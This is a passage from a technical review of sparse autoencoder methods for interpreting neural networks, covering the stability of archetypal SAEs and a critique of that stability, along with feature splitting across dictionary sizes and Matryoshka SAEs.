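The allowed wedge in the example was narrow because all three points lay on one side of the origin. Subtracting their mean, (3, 2), moves them to (−1, −1), (1, −1) and (0, 2). The origin is now inside the triangle, and every direction is available. The direction (1, 0), which was out of reach before, is a weighted average of the second and third points:

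$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,(1,-1) + \tfrac{1}{3}\,(0,2) = \big(\tfrac{2}{3},\,0\big)$$

The opposite direction is available at the same length. The triangle extends 2 units up and 1 unit down, so the maximum length depends on the direction, but every direction is available.

The same is true of any data with a mean of zero. Fel and colleagues do not give this argument, but it takes only a few lines. Let $u$ be any non-zero vector in the span of the data, so that $u = \sum_j \beta_j a_j$ for some numbers $\beta_j$, which may be negative. Because the data points sum to zero, adding the same constant $M$ to every $\beta_j$ changes nothing:

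$$u = \sum_j (\beta_j + M)\,a_j$$

Choose $M$ large enough that none of the new weights is negative, and let $s$ be their sum. Dividing by $s$ gives

$$\frac{u}{s} = \sum_j \frac{\beta_j + M}{s}\,a_j$$

The weights on the right are non-negative and sum to one, so $u/s$ is in the hull. The constraint therefore limits a decoder direction's length, but the direction can still point anywhere in the span. In the example, $u = (1, 0)$ has $\beta = (-\tfrac12, \tfrac12, 0)$. Taking $M = \tfrac12$ gives the weights $(0, 1, \tfrac12)$, which sum to $\tfrac32$, so the length is $\tfrac23$, as found above.

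The argument also works for centroids if each one is the exact mean of its cluster and $C$ includes every cluster. Their plain average may not be zero, but their average is zero when each centroid counts in proportion to its cluster's share $p_j$ of the data. Adding $Mp_j$ to each weight instead of $M$ therefore gives the same result. With 32,000 centroids in 768 dimensions, the span is almost certainly the whole activation space.

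Relaxation removes even the restriction to the span. If the origin is in the hull, the hull part of a decoder direction can be zero, leaving $\Lambda_i$ free to point in any direction for any $\delta > 0$.

With TopK, a larger activation makes up for a short decoder direction without any penalty. An L1 penalty would grow with the activation, so the limit on direction length would matter more.

It is unclear whether this applies to the published results. Fel and colleagues write that they standardised each coordinate of the activations, which includes subtracting the mean, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public notebook or code library. When Brzozowski and Chung clustered DINOv2 activations, the centroids had an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.298 before centring and −0.001 afterwards. If the points were otherwise scattered evenly, an offset that large would put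 the origin well outside the hull, and the constraint would exclude many directions.

In a later archetypal dictionary for DINOv2, the origin must have been inside the data's convex hull or very close to it. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found pairs of decoder directions in this dictionary that were almost exact opposites, such as one for white shirts and one for black shirts. If a hull contains points in opposite directions from the origin, it also contains the line segment between them, which passes through the origin. Their construction has no relaxation term that could have produced the pairs in some other way.

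Training may not find a direction even when the hull permits it. Brzozowski and Chung centred activations from Pythia-160M before training, but their archetypal SAE still explained only 75.8% of the variance, compared with 93.7% for an ordinary TopK SAE. This is probably because each row of $W$ starts with all its weight on one centroid, and reaching a direction far from every centroid may require spreading that weight over many of them. The resulting vector is often short, so the encoder also has to learn larger activation values.

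### Agreement and reconstruction on DINOv2

Fel and colleagues compared RA-SAE with three ordinary SAEs and two older methods on DINOv2, training for 50 passes over about 1.28 million images. The dictionaries had 2,000 features, and 90% of activation values were zero, which implies about 200 active features per token. This is much denser than most of the language-model SAEs described so far. They averaged their stability score over four runs. Its definition allows a decoder direction to match its opposite, so it is the same measure as PW-MCC.

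| Design | Explained variance | PW-MCC | Cosine with nearest data point | Highest cosine within dictionary | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 83.9% | 0.710 | 0.55 | 0.838 | 86.8 |
| TopK | 89.5% | 0.542 | 0.45 | 0.728 | 141.6 |
| JumpReLU | 89.9% | 0.539 | 0.45 | 0.560 | 128.0 |
| Semi-NMF | 67.4% | 0.925 | 0.57 | 0.999 | 5.4 |
| Convex-NMF | 55.5% | 0.933 | 0.91 | 0.999 | 6.7 |
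| RA-SAE | 89.3% | 0.927 | 0.94 | 0.973 | 5.9 |

RA-SAE explains slightly less variance than TopK (89.34% against 89.52%), but its results are far more consistent across runs. The ReLU SAE is also more stable than TopK but reconstructs less accurately, as Gerasimov and colleagues found on GPT-2.

The two older methods are variants of non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a data matrix by a product of two smaller matrices. Semi-NMF requires only the activation values to be non-negative. Convex-NMF also requires each direction to be a weighted average of data points, as A-SAE does. Neither uses a trained encoder. Fel and colleagues conclude that archetypal SAEs combine the stability of the older methods with the reconstruction of modern SAEs. The table supports this, but it doesn't show that the hull constraint causes the stability, because Semi-NMF's directions can point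 anywhere and its results are as consistent across runs as those of the two methods with the constraint.

RA-SAE's directions are also very close to the data, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to the nearest activation vector, compared with 0.45 for TopK. Training may have moved the directions towards the data, or they may have stayed near the centroids where they started.

These results are hard to compare with those of other designs. Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond SAEs* that studies of SAE consistency, including the one on archetypal SAEs, use different dictionary sizes, sparsity levels and training procedures, so it isn't clear which gains would remain in a matched comparison. They ran such a comparison for six existing SAE designs on two vision and two language models, but did not include archetypal SAEs.

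### Directions that share a component

RA-SAE's stable rank is much lower than TopK's, at 5.9 compared with 141.6. The definition is

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\lVert D\rVert_F^2}{\lVert D\rVert_2^2}$$

If all decoder directions have length one, the numerator is the dictionary size, and the denominator is the largest sum of their squared cosines with any single direction. The reciprocal of the ratio is therefore their average squared cosine with the direction that gives the largest sum. This average is 0.17 for RA-SAE and 0.007 for TopK, which correspond to typical cosines of 0.41 and 0.08.

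Fel and colleagues count a low stable rank as an advantage because it may indicate that the features form an organised structure, but it also has a practical drawback. Suppressing one feature to see what it does also changes the component it shares with many others, which is typically about 40% of the feature's length. Directions that stay near the data are likely to have such a component, either from an offset or from a direction in which the activations vary strongly.

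The shared component alone cannot explain the agreement between runs. A stable rank of 5.9 means the average cosine between two directions in the same dictionary is at most 0.17, far below the 0.927 agreement between runs. The dictionary also hasn't collapsed to six dimensions, since its effective rank, which depends less on the strongest direction, is 310, compared with 372 for TopK.

A dictionary's coherence is the highest cosine between any two of its directions. RA-SAE has a coherence of 0.973, so at least two of its features are nearly duplicates, while the TopK dictionary has a coherence of 0.728. Coherence depends on a single pair, so it doesn't measure how much of the dictionary is redundant.

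RA-SAE scores 0.012 on negative interference, against 135.7 for TopK. Lower is better, since the score rises when features that fire together have opposing directions and partly cancel. The score also rises with the size of the activation values. If hull directions are longer than unit length, they need smaller activation values, so part of the gap may come from scale.

### Classifier directions and known objects

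Features can agree between runs without being meaningful, so Fel and colleagues added two tests with a known target. The first checks whether the dictionary contains the directions that an image classifier uses to recognise each class. For each class, the researchers find the decoder direction most similar to the classifier's weight vector, then average these similarities over all classes to get a score called plausibility. A score of 1 would mean that the dictionary contains every class direction exactly.

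| Model | Design | 512 features | 1,000 | 4,000 | 32,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | TopK | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| | A-SAE | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| | RA-SAE, δ = 1 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| ResNet | TopK | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| | A-SAE | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| | RA-SAE, δ = 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| ViT | TopK | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| | A-SAE | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
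| | RA-SAE, δ = 1 | 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

With 32,000 features, RA-SAE with $\delta = 1$ scores highest on all three models. On ConvNeXt with 512 or 1,000 features, however, it scores below TopK, as does a version with $\delta = 0.1$. A-SAE beats TopK at every size, so the relaxation appears to lower scores in small ConvNeXt dictionaries. The best $\delta$ therefore depends on the model and the dictionary size, and users have to tune it.

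The TopK scores on ConvNeXt are low. In 2,048 dimensions, the best match for a vector among 32,000 random directions has a cosine of about 0.09, so 0.17 is not far above chance. But the test may favour any dictionary that stays close to the data. A classifier's weight vector for "rabbit" has to respond strongly to typical rabbit activations, so it probably has a fairly high cosine with their average. Testing a dictionary of untrained centroids would show how much any such bias contributes to the scores, but Fel and colleagues compare only with TopK.

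The second test measures whether features separate objects in artificial images. Fel and colleagues made twelve data sets, each with 9 to 20 kinds of object, such as different gems. Every image was a collage of four objects. They trained each method on 2,000 images and gave it as many features as there were kinds of object. For each kind, they looked for the single feature and threshold that best predicted whether it was in the image.

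On DINOv2 activations, the average accuracy was 0.948 for A-SAE, 0.945 for RA-SAE and 0.814 for TopK. The gap was similar on the other three image models. This gap is larger than it looks, because each image contains only four objects. A feature that never fires is correct whenever its object is absent, so it would score between 0.56 and 0.80, depending on how many kinds of object there are.

The data alone explain this result less well than they explain the plausibility scores. K-means, which uses the centroids directly, scored only 0.768, and Convex-NMF, which has the same hull constraint, scored 0.765. The improvement must come from combining the constraint or the centroid start with a trained sparse encoder. Separating the effects of the constraint and the centroid start would require running an ordinary TopK SAE from the same centroids. The test is also much easier than real use, because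 each method is given the number of features to learn. It measures how well features match objects, but it doesn't measure stability because it never compares features across runs.

Fel and colleagues also give examples of what RA-SAE learned in a larger DINOv2 dictionary of 16,000 features. One feature fired on the shadows of dogs, and another fired on barbers but not their customers. For images of rabbits, RA-SAE found separate features for ears, face and paws, while the TopK features were less specific. These are selected examples, but they suggest that staying near the data does not restrict the features to whole objects or broad categories.

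### Later uses on images and text

*Into the Rabbit Hull* describes the largest of these later uses, a dictionary of 32,000 features for DINOv2. Its decoder directions are averages of 128,000 centroids, four times as many as in the original experiments. Although only 8 features are active per token, the dictionary explains more than 88% of the variance. The researchers chose the archetypal design because of the earlier stability results and used the dictionary to study how DINOv2 works. They found, for instance, that classification relies partly on features that fire everywhere except on the object.

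"Into the Rabbit Hull" proposes that activations have an archetypal structure. Each attention head in a transformer outputs a weighted average of vectors, and the model adds the heads' outputs together. A token could therefore be a sum of several weighted averages, with one representing a rabbit among animals, another brown among colours and a third fluffy among textures. This would partly restore the second requirement of archetypal analysis, which archetypal SAEs drop, that data points be averages of archetypes. If the proposal is right, SAEs are wrong to describe these activations as sparse sums of single directions, and a more stable dictionary would not fix that.

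Results on language models have been poor so far, including the low explained variance on Pythia-160M and Gerasimov and colleagues' weak reconstructions on text. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) mention in *HiPACE* that an archetypal SAE collapsed on Pythia activations. All the words they tested from a family of related concepts, such as kinds of fruit, had the same strongest feature.

Zhang and colleagues offer a possible explanation. In their model, each specific concept, such as apple or banana, is the sum of a parent direction for fruit and a part of its own with length $\alpha$. Suppose that $s$ of the $S$ specific concepts are present at once and that each active feature costs $\lambda$. A single parent feature is then cheaper than $s$ specific ones when

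$$\lambda \ge \frac{\alpha^2 s}{s-1}$$

They argue that the hull cannot contain a pure "apple" direction, because every weighted average also includes some of the other fruits. Specific features then reconstruct the data less well, and the threshold is multiplied by $1 - s/S$. With $\alpha = 1$ and two of four concepts present, it drops from 2 to 1, so the SAE would lose its specific features at half the sparsity penalty.

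Zhang and colleagues call this argument a heuristic, and it fails for the exact hull of the data in their own model. Concepts in that model occur independently, so some inputs contain only one. With eight concepts and the 30% probability they used in simulations, each concept appears alone in about 2.5% of inputs. The hull contains every data point, so it includes these pure examples. The argument is more plausible for the centroids that archetypal SAEs use in practice, because k-means may group pure examples with mixed ones and average them together.

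## Testing whether the convex hull or the shared starting point makes archetypal runs agree

Brzozowski and Chung argue that archetypal runs agree because they start from the same dictionary. When they gave each run a different starting dictionary on Pythia-160M, archetypal runs agreed less closely than TopK runs. TopK runs that started from the archetypal starting dictionary agreed more closely than archetypal runs did. Both results are evidence against the hull constraint being the cause of the agreement. But the experiments are small, and they don't include archetypal runs with different starts on DINOv2, the model used for the original score of 0.927.

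### Identical dictionaries before training

Archetypal training begins with the weight matrix $W$ as the identity and the correction $\Lambda$ as zero, so feature $i$ starts at centroid $i$. Two runs with the same centroids $C$ therefore have a matched cosine of 1 before training.

The runs still differ in batch order and in their starting encoder weights, but these affect the decoder directions only through training. The TopK runs in the original comparison had no shared starting dictionary. The archetypal runs therefore began in perfect agreement and fell to a score of 0.927, while the TopK score of 0.542 mostly reflects agreement that arose during training. The pseudocode published by Fel and colleagues includes the identity start, and their paper describes clustering the whole data set once, so the objection doesn't depend on unpublished code.

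A shared starting point doesn't guarantee that runs agree at the end of training, so their agreement has to be measured. The relaxation limit $\delta$ applies to the distance from $WC$, which itself moves as $W$ trains. It therefore doesn't ensure that the final distance between runs stays below $2\delta$, as Brzozowski and Chung suggest it does. They also used $\delta = 1$, which would make the bound 2, already the maximum cosine distance.

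Fel and colleagues do have a theoretical argument that free dictionaries depend more on the seed. Let $Z$ be the matrix of activation values, with one row per input. If $Z$ is held fixed, gradient descent moves a free dictionary in the direction

$$Z^{\top}A - Z^{\top}Z\,D$$

The first term pulls the decoder directions towards the data. The second depends on the current dictionary, and they argue that it therefore depends on the seed. But the update to $W$ is the same expression multiplied by $C^{\top}$, so the hull constraint doesn't remove the second term. That term alone also doesn't make the final dictionary depend on the seed. With $Z$ fixed and $Z^{\top}Z$ invertible, there is one best dictionary, and gradient descent can reach it from any start. Different starts lead to different dictionaries because $Z$ also changes during training.

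### Training from different starting dictionaries

To test for convergence, Brzozowski and Chung trained pairs of SAEs on layer 6 of Pythia-160M, with 4,096 features and $k = 20$. They subtracted the mean from the activations, clustered 500,000 of them into 4,096 centroids, and trained each SAE on 50 million tokens. Every 100 steps they measured the average cosine distance from each feature to its nearest neighbour in the other run.

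Archetypal runs with the usual shared start stayed at zero distance throughout. For a second pair of archetypal runs, the researchers drew $W$ and $\Lambda$ at random for each run and kept only $C$ the same. These runs started about 0.88 apart, which is close to chance, since the nearest of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of about 0.13. They ended about 0.35 apart, compared with about 0.17 for TopK runs with random starts.

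Archetypal dictionaries can therefore converge, but in this experiment they converged less than TopK dictionaries. Brzozowski and Chung put their rate at roughly half that of TopK, but this ratio describes the remaining distance better than the progress made. If the TopK runs also started near chance, the archetypal runs made about three-quarters as much progress.

The shared centroids should, if anything, have helped the archetypal runs agree, so the result counts against the claim that the constraint brings runs together. But some of the slow convergence may come from the random start rather than the hull. If a row of $W$ spreads its weight over thousands of centred centroids, they nearly cancel and leave a very short vector. The feature then has to concentrate its weight on fewer centroids before its vector can have much length.

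Each run could avoid the problem by starting from a different random selection of centroids, but this requires more centroids than features. With 4,096 of each, selecting a different centroid for each feature uses all of them, so every run would start from the same dictionary in a different order.

### TopK from the same centroids

For a second set of experiments, Brzozowski and Chung adapted the original paper's public notebook, which uses DINOv2 activations from images of one class, rabbits. They added a version for layer 6 of Pythia-160M with text from WikiText-103, and again subtracted the mean in both. After 20 passes over the data, they measured the distance between runs as one minus the matched cosine.

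| Design | Starting dictionary | DINOv2 distance | DINOv2 explained variance | Pythia distance | Pythia explained variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | Random | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | Shared centroids | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| Archetypal, projection disabled | Shared centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |
| TopK | Shared centroids | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

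On DINOv2, starting TopK from shared centroids cut the distance between runs from 0.433 to 0.068. Adding the archetypal constraint while keeping the same start raised it to 0.243. The order is the same on Pythia, but the differences are smaller. So TopK runs can agree closely without the constraint if they share a start, and they also reconstruct the activations better than runs with the constraint.

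The archetypal SAE with its projection disabled is the same model as TopK with shared centroids, so it is not separate evidence. Disabling the projection freezes $W$ and removes the limit on $\Lambda$. The code then trains $\Lambda$ as an ordinary dictionary that starts at $C$. With the same random seeds, the two programs return identical numbers, as Brzozowski and Chung acknowledge.

That leaves three of the four combinations of start and constraint, with no test of archetypal SAEs from different random starts. The trajectory experiment tests this combination on Pythia, with different text and a different distance measure, but no experiment tests it on DINOv2. We therefore don't know whether the constraint would help or hinder convergence on the kind of model Fel and colleagues designed it for.

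Runs with shared centroids start at zero distance, so they can only drift apart. On Pythia, archetypal runs that began with identical dictionaries ended up 0.170 apart, almost as far as the 0.200 between TopK runs that began with unrelated ones. This is a poor result for a method meant to improve stability, and it shows that a shared start isn't always enough to keep runs close together.

The cause of the extra drift is less clear, because switching from archetypal to ordinary TopK removes the hull constraint but also replaces the thousands of weights behind each decoder direction with a direction that trains freely. A cleaner test of the hull constraint would keep $W$ trainable but allow negative weights, so that directions could leave the hull without changing the rest of the design.

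With the same centroid start, the archetypal version also explains less variance than TopK, by about 3 percentage points on DINOv2 and 16 on Pythia. In the original experiment, the gap on DINOv2 was only 0.2 points. All the DINOv2 SAEs in the notebook experiment explain less than 58% of the variance, against about 89% for the original TopK and RA-SAE runs, and the notebook's archetypal runs have a matched cosine of only 0.757. Brzozowski and Chung show that a shared start can produce agreement as high as the published 0.927, but they reach that level only with TopK, not with the archetypal design.

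### How much an offset inflates cosine similarity

Brzozowski and Chung also object that an offset shared by all the activations may have inflated the original scores. They compare this to the stars of a distant galaxy, which lie in nearly the same direction from Earth even though they are far apart.

The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Suppose each decoder direction is the sum of a shared offset and a part of its own, with the two at right angles and the individual parts equally long. Let $b$ be the cosine between two directions whose individual parts are unrelated, and let $c$ be the cosine between the individual parts of a matched pair. The measured cosine is then

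$$b + (1-b)\,c$$

Before centring, the centroids had an average pairwise cosine of 0.362 on Pythia-160M and 0.298 on DINOv2. In this simple model, the Pythia figure corresponds to an offset about three-quarters as long as the individual parts.

With the DINOv2 value for $b$, individual parts with a cosine of 0.5 would give a measured cosine of 0.65. The inflation is small when two directions already match well. To produce the original archetypal score of 0.927, the individual parts would need a cosine of about 0.90, so an offset of this size explains very little of that score. It might still have made the comparison with TopK uneven, because randomly initialized decoder directions don't start with the shared component.

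The offset also doesn't fully explain the lower archetypal agreement in the notebook experiment. Adding it back would raise the matched cosine from 0.757 to about 0.83, well below 0.927. Training data, training length and the number of centroids are other possible reasons for the gap.

It is unclear whether the original scores contain the offset, because the paper describes standardized activations but the public code has no standardization step. After auditing the code, Brzozowski and Chung conclude at one point that the reported scores lacked the correction, but their appendix limits this claim to the scores in the notebook. The narrower claim is safer, because Fel and colleagues may have used other code to prepare the activations for the large experiments.

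The audit also includes an objection to standardization itself. Standardization subtracts the mean and then divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The division makes the result depend on which coordinates store the activations, and that choice is arbitrary in a language model's residual stream. Brzozowski and Chung recommend subtracting the mean without rescaling.

### What the experiments leave open

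The evidence comes from one class of images and one layer of one small language model. Brzozowski and Chung mostly used the reference settings and did no hyperparameter sweep. They acknowledge that other settings might favour the constraint and that longer training could change how the designs rank. With longer training, agreement between TopK runs can keep rising well after reconstruction has levelled off, and agreement between archetypal runs might too. The number of centroids also matters. The trajectory experiment had one centroid per feature, while the DINOv2 comparison that produced the 0.927 had 16, which gave each decoder direction many more points to combine.

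Archetypal runs with a shared start also gave different results in the two Pythia experiments, staying at zero distance in one and ending 0.170 apart in the other. The experiments used different distance measures, but this is unlikely to explain the discrepancy, because nearest-neighbour matching and one-to-one matching both give zero when every feature has an exact match in the other run and no run contains duplicates.

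The different text and training length may explain some of it. But an exactly flat line is still surprising, because archetypal dictionaries with random starts moved a long way in the same number of steps. Perhaps the dictionaries that started at centroids barely moved. Or the two runs may also have shared their encoder weights and batch order, which would make them the same run twice. Both explanations are consistent with a shared start, but the flat line is weak evidence that archetypal training preserves one, and the 0.170 suggests that it often doesn't.

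In an independent study, Choi and colleagues tried archetypal SAEs for a comparison of SAE designs on models that included DINOv2. Their seeds changed both the starting weights and the data order. They could not get results stable enough for a reliable comparison, so they left the design out. This suggests that archetypal SAEs are sensitive to their settings, but Choi and colleagues give no scores for the failed runs, so the failure is weak evidence about whether successful runs would converge on the same features.

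Brzozowski and Chung, who propose their own constraint in *Aligned Training* (2026), call the archetypal gains "an artifact of shared initialization" without limiting the claim to the settings they tested. Their experiments support only the weaker claim that the original comparison can't separate the effect of the constraint from that of the shared starting point, and that the constraint didn't help in the one direct test of convergence, on Pythia.

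### Is a fixed start part of the method?

Fel and colleagues don't appear to have published a reply to the critique. *Archetypal SAEs* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025), a blog post that predates the critique, attributes the agreement between runs to the constraint and doesn't discuss the shared start. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel and colleagues) describes its larger dictionary as initialized at random, so the identity start may not be essential to the design. Comparing several such dictionaries would provide useful evidence.

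A defender of archetypal SAEs could reply that the centroids are part of the method, because the dictionary is supposed to come from the data and k-means is a reasonable way to choose a starting point. Principal component analysis also gives the same answer each time, and this isn't considered a flaw.

This reply is good enough for some purposes. If a research group publishes its centroids with its training recipe, others can more easily recover similar features and reuse the labels. It is also useful to know if the features barely change when batch order and encoder weights do. But this kind of reproducibility doesn't require the hull constraint. Ordinary TopK SAEs could start from the same centroids, and in the notebook experiment they agreed better that way. Even a published random dictionary could be the shared starting point, though it might work less well.

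The reply doesn't help when researchers use a feature's recurrence across runs as evidence that it reflects something in the model, because a shared starting point alone can make features recur. Gerasimov and colleagues also start their pooled SAEs from a chosen dictionary, but its features had already recurred across runs with different starting weights, a check that a single k-means clustering doesn't provide.

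The comparison with principal component analysis also holds only if k-means returns nearly the same centroids each time. K-means often reaches different local optima depending on its starting points. Choi and colleagues clustered SAE features from CLIP, an image model, and compared the agreement between runs with the agreement from repeating k-means on a single dictionary, because the clustering itself was a source of variation. With 32,000 centroids, repeated clusterings can differ in many ways.

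### Rerunning k-means for each run

The missing test is to give each archetypal run its own centroids. Researchers would repeat k-means with a different seed and sample of activations, and would also change the encoder weights and batch order. For each set of centroids, they would train an archetypal SAE and an ordinary TopK SAE from the same starting dictionary, and another TopK SAE from a random one. They would track the distance between runs from the first training step onward and report it alongside reconstruction quality.

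Fel and colleagues may have done part of this. They mention that altering 5% or 10% of the data gave a similar trend to changing the seed, but they don't say whether they reran k-means on the altered data, and they don't give separate scores for archetypal SAEs.

The test would first measure how well the centroid sets agree before any SAE training. If two clusterings already had a matched cosine of 0.9, the data would largely determine the starting dictionary. That would make a fixed start much easier to justify, though k-means would account for most of the agreement between runs. If the centroid sets agreed poorly, the SAE runs would have to converge during training to agree. That convergence could be attributed to the hull constraint only if archetypal runs came closer together than TopK runs started from the same centroids.

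Researchers could also skip k-means and use sampled activations as candidate points instead of centroids. The method's software library supports this option, according to the Kempner Institute's documentation, *Archetypal Sparse Autoencoders (TopK & Jump)*. Each run could then use its own random sample, so the starting dictionaries would differ while every decoder direction stayed close to real data.

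## Matryoshka autoencoders and agreement across dictionary sizes

Changing the dictionary size alters features more than retraining at the same size. Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs on layer 8 of GPT-2 Small, with dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features. When they compared SAEs of the same size, 94% of the features in one had a neighbour in the other with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Only 57% of the features in the 1,536-feature SAE had such a neighbour in the 768-feature SAE. Labels written for one dictionary therefore carry over poorly to a larger one.

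Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, address this by training several dictionary sizes inside a single SAE, so the sizes within one run share features by design. But in every large comparison so far, Matryoshka SAEs have agreed less between runs than ordinary SAEs.

### New features and variants of old ones

To find out what a larger dictionary adds, Leask and colleagues inserted its features into a smaller SAE and measured the change in reconstruction error, a method they call SAE stitching. Let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the part of the activation that the smaller SAE misses. Inserting feature $j$, with a decoder direction of length one, changes the squared error by

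$$f_j^2 - 2f_j\,(d_j \cdot e)$$

The error falls if the missing part's component along $d_j$ is greater than half of $f_j$. It rises if the smaller SAE already represents the same information, because the stitched SAE then counts it twice.

Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers used cosine similarity to sort features into two groups. They called a feature novel if its cosine with its nearest neighbour in the smaller SAE was below 0.7, and a reconstruction feature otherwise. Between the two smallest GPT-2 SAEs, 657 of the 1,536 features were novel. One of them fired on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had cosines of about 0.3. The smaller SAE's average error was 3.29 when this feature was active and 2.70 when it wasn't. Inserting all the novel features cut the smaller SAE's error by almost 10%, which is about half the gap between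 the two SAEs.

Reconstruction features have to replace existing features rather than be added to them. Leask and colleagues linked every pair of features above the threshold and swapped each connected group as a unit. The swaps usually reduced the number of active features, since the larger SAE describes the same information more sparsely. By inserting novel features and then swapping the rest, they gradually went from 768 features to 12,288. Both kinds of step improved reconstruction on average.

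Some of the swapped groups showed ordinary feature splitting. In others, one feature of the larger SAE resembled several features of the smaller one, as a "blue square" feature would resemble both "blue" and "square". To test whether large dictionaries contain many such combinations, the researchers trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to describe each of 49,152 directions. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E.

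The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions. Given explanations of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the features of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the researchers replaced the meta-SAE's directions with their nearest neighbours from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, the fit worsened only slightly. Many features in a large dictionary therefore seem to combine features from smaller ones, though 45% of the variance remains unexplained. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single size gives the right features and advise choosing the size to suit the task.

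### The Matryoshka loss

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, wanted one SAE that keeps general features as well as specific ones. They give the features a fixed order and require good reconstructions from the first few features alone. A prefix is the first $m$ features in that order, and its reconstruction is

$$\hat{x}_m = b_{dec} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(x)\,d_i$$

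The loss adds up the errors of several prefixes:

$$L(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,L_{aux}$$

Here $M$ is the set of prefix lengths, which includes the full dictionary, and $L_{aux}$ is the usual auxiliary loss for dead features. In the main experiments, $M$ was {2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720, 65,536}. Feature 100 belongs to all five prefixes and so affects all five errors, while feature 50,000 affects only the last. An ordinary BatchTopK SAE is the case with a single prefix.

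BatchTopK selects the active features once, from the full dictionary, and each prefix uses whichever of them it contains. In a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 features and an L0 of 32, an average of 22 active features were among the first 2,304. The early features fire often because they have to produce a usable reconstruction on their own. Because there are so few, each reduces reconstruction error most by representing something that occurs in many inputs.

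Fixed-prefix SAEs use the same prefix lengths throughout training, while random-prefix SAEs sample new lengths for each batch from a distribution that favours short prefixes. Random lengths give a smoother ordering because a boundary can fall almost anywhere. Bussmann and colleagues found that random lengths performed similarly to fixed lengths or slightly worse on their benchmarks, and used fixed lengths for the main experiments.

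### How a general feature loses "Lily"

Suppose a language model represents "she" by a direction $p$, which marks a word as female, and "Lily" by $p + l$, where $l$ is specific to that name. Let $p$ and $l$ be orthogonal unit vectors. An SAE with two features can reconstruct both representations perfectly in two ways.

| Decoder directions | Features active on "Lily" | Error on "Lily", both features | Error on "Lily", first feature only |
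|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ and $l$ | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| $p$ and $(p+l)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1 | 0 | 2 |

A flat SAE (one without nested prefixes) favours the second dictionary because that dictionary needs only one active feature for "Lily". But the first feature then fires on every female word except "Lily". This is called feature absorption, and someone reading the feature's activations might conclude that the model doesn't treat "Lily" as female.

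Suppose we add a prefix that contains only the first feature. In the second dictionary, this feature is inactive on "Lily", so the prefix reconstructs nothing and has an error of 2. In the first dictionary, the prefix recovers $p$ and has an error of 1. Absorption therefore adds 1 to the loss each time "Lily" occurs. It may still lower the total loss if the active feature it frees reduces the error elsewhere by more than 1, so nesting makes absorption less favorable but doesn't rule it out.

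The example also shows that the method adds a penalty for absorption only when a prefix ends between the general feature and the specific one. If both are among the first 2,048 features, every prefix contains both, and absorption is penalized no more than in a flat SAE.

Nesting can also tilt the general feature slightly away from its true direction, because the first feature would reconstruct "Lily" better on its own if it tilted towards $l$. If "Lily" made up a tenth of the female words, the best tilt in this example would be about 3°, ignoring sparsity.

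Bussmann and colleagues found this pattern of absorption in a four-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. In the single example they selected, one feature in a flat SAE with 300 features fired on "she", "her", "girl" and names such as "Lily" and "Sue". The closest feature in a 1,000-feature SAE no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", because each name now had its own feature. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 features and the same average sparsity also had a separate feature for each name, but its general feature still fired on both.

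Another test used artificial data with a known hierarchy. Twenty features formed a tree, and a child could be active only when its parent was. A standard SAE with 20 features learned parents that became inactive when their children were active. The Matryoshka version kept the parents active and recovered the true directions with little overlap. This was an easy test because the data had 20 dimensions, enough to give each feature its own direction, and the SAE had exactly the right number of features.

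### Results on Gemma-2-2B

The main experiment used SAEs with 65,536 features on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, trained on 500 million tokens. To measure absorption, Bussmann and colleagues trained linear classifiers to detect a token's first letter from the raw activations. They then counted how often the matching SAE feature failed to fire because a feature for the specific token had taken over. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

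| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Features needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Unexplained variance | 28% | 30% |

Matryoshka autoencoders reconstruct activations slightly less accurately than the other autoencoders, and the difference had even less effect on the language model's predictions. When the researchers fed the reconstructions back into Gemma, it predicted the next token about as well with the Matryoshka versions as with the others, at least when many features were active.

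Two tests measured concept erasure. In one, a classifier learned professions from data in which every nurse was female. The researchers then removed the gender features to see whether it could still recognise the profession. In the other, they removed the features for one class and checked whether only that class became harder to classify. Matryoshka SAEs did clearly better than six other designs on both tests. They also beat BatchTopK at every sparsity on probing, which tests how well a classifier can detect a concept from a few chosen features.

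Decoder directions also overlapped less in Matryoshka SAEs. The average cosine similarity between a feature and its nearest neighbour in the same dictionary was substantially lower than in BatchTopK SAEs. A meta-SAE explained 42% of the variance in the decoder directions of a 36,864-feature Matryoshka SAE, compared with 55% for BatchTopK.

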